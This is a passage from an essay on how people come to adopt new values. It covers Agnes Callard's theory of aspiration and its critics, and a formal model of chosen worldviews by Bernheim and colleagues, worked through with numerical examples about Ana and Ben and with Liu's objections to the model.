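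Callard therefore has a good answer to her own dilemma, because a value can grow out of an earlier attitude without following from it. The process still has an unchosen beginning, though. In one of her examples, a man happens to be in Osaka, where the exceptional food awakens an interest in cooking that he spends years developing. The years of work are his own, but he didn't use any standard to choose the initial interest. Strawson could accept this story and still deny that the man is ultimately responsible for his passion.

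Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a long review of the book, grants that Callard has identified a real phenomenon but finds her theory of it "more baffling than enlightening". Wolfson objects that she puts strange limits on what can count as a reason for pursuing something, and that her aspirants take so little pleasure in what they do. As Wolfson reads her, they have only an intellectual respect for their pursuits and no desire to engage in them.

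If we allow that a music student already enjoys music a little, her case looks more ordinary. Callard argues that her present desire would explain only why she listens, and not why she tries to deepen the desire. But desires also deepen without anybody trying. A woman might go to concerts for the modest pleasure they give her and find after two years that she can't do without them. Her earlier desire gave her a reason to go to each concert, and her stronger love of music was a side effect she never chose.

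The later self may also not deserve its authority. After taking enough of the pills in Scott Alexander's story, Gandhi would approve of murder and think that, as a pacifist, he had failed to understand its value. Callard can reply that taking pills isn't learning to see a value, but she then needs a way to tell learning from corruption other than the later self's approval, since the later self approves in both cases.

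### Weighing present and future outlooks

Economists usually take a person's preferences as fixed. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) instead models people who adopt worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences. A worldview assigns a score to each action, and a person can hold a mixture, such as half of one worldview and half of another. In each period, she chooses an action and her worldview for the next period.

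She judges a future action partly by the worldview she has now and partly by the one she expects to have then. If U(w, x) is the score that worldview w gives to action x, the value of an action one period ahead is

(1 − λ) × U(her worldview then, the action) + λ × U(her worldview now, the action).

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a high λ means low "mindset flexibility". She adds up these values over all later periods, with the usual discounting, and includes the score her present worldview gives her present action. At λ = 0, she would care only how each future action will seem to her when she takes it, while at λ = 1, she would judge it entirely by her present worldview. The two participants in the online exchange about paperclips argued for these two extremes.

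Liu's *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences* (2026) gives a set of scores that illustrates the rule. In a story invented here to accompany those scores, Ana gives equal weight to a career outlook and a family outlook, and can work part time, work long hours or give up work.

| What Ana does | Career outlook | Family outlook | Her balanced outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works part time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
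| Works long hours | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Gives up work | −3 | 1 | −1 |

If she adopts the career outlook completely, she will work long hours, which are worth 1 by her new outlook and −1 by her present one. The switch is therefore worth (1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (−1) = 1 − 2λ in each period, compared with 0 for staying balanced. She gains by switching if λ = 0.3, since the switch is then worth 0.4, but does better to stay balanced if λ = 0.7, since it is then worth −0.4.

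People in the model can foresee their later choices but can't bind themselves to them, so their outlook can change gradually. The online appendix by Bernheim and colleagues has formulas for a case in which one outlook is happier than the other whatever the person does. Suppose, with invented scores, that Ben starts with an anxious outlook that scores keeping his job at 0 and quitting at −8, while an easygoing outlook would score them at 4 and 6. With λ and the discount factor both at 0.5, Ben reduces the weight on his anxious outlook from 100 per cent to 48, then to 20, then to 0. He keeps the job during the first two stages and enjoys it more, and then he quits.

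At the start, Ben values the next period at 1.04, the one after at 1.6, and every period after he quits at −1. Counting the next period in full and discounting the rest, he values the gradual change at 1.04 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.34, compared with 0 for never changing. Becoming completely easygoing at once would be worth −2. He would most like to become fairly easygoing and keep the job, but he knows that by then he will want to become completely easygoing.

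Ben's anxious outlook alone would never have approved of quitting, so the endorsement claim is false of that outlook, though it is true of the weighted rule, which he applies at every stage but didn't choose. Bernheim and colleagues also consider people who choose their flexibility along with their outlook. Such a person could revise λ, but she would have to start from a λ she already had.

### Objections to the model

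Bernheim and colleagues conjectured that when flexibility is low, people end up with a pure worldview rather than a mixture. Liu uses scores like Ana's to argue that this is wrong. If λ is above one half, she keeps working part time forever, and the weight on her career outlook stays between 25 and 75 per cent. This holds in every stationary equilibrium, meaning every fixed pattern of choice in which each of her later selves does what is best by its own weighing of outlooks. Yet if she had started with either pure outlook, she would have kept it. People with the same options and flexibility can therefore settle into different values if they start from different ones.

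The mixture lasts only because both outlooks give part-time work exactly the same score. Liu proves that if every action a person might choose has a single worldview that values it most, she approaches a pure worldview in any such equilibrium, though this may take a very long time. However long the period, if Ana's two outlooks differed little enough over part-time work, she would very probably still be working part time at the end of it.

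The model also starts from a list of worldviews that are already scored. This suits someone choosing between outlooks she understands, but Callard's music student couldn't score an appreciation she doesn't yet have.

Even when a person understands the outlooks well, their scores need a common scale. Liu points out that adding a constant to one worldview's scores can change which worldview a person chooses, even though it doesn't change how that worldview ranks actions. If we add 4 to every score in Ana's career column and keep λ at 0.7, part-time work now scores 2 by her balanced outlook and long hours score 1. Adopting the career outlook is then worth 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2, which is more than the 2 she gets by staying as she is. Before the addition, it was worth less than staying. To know whether she should convert, Ana would have to know how satisfied a committed careerist is compared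 with a committed parent, and neither outlook's ranking of her three options contains that information.
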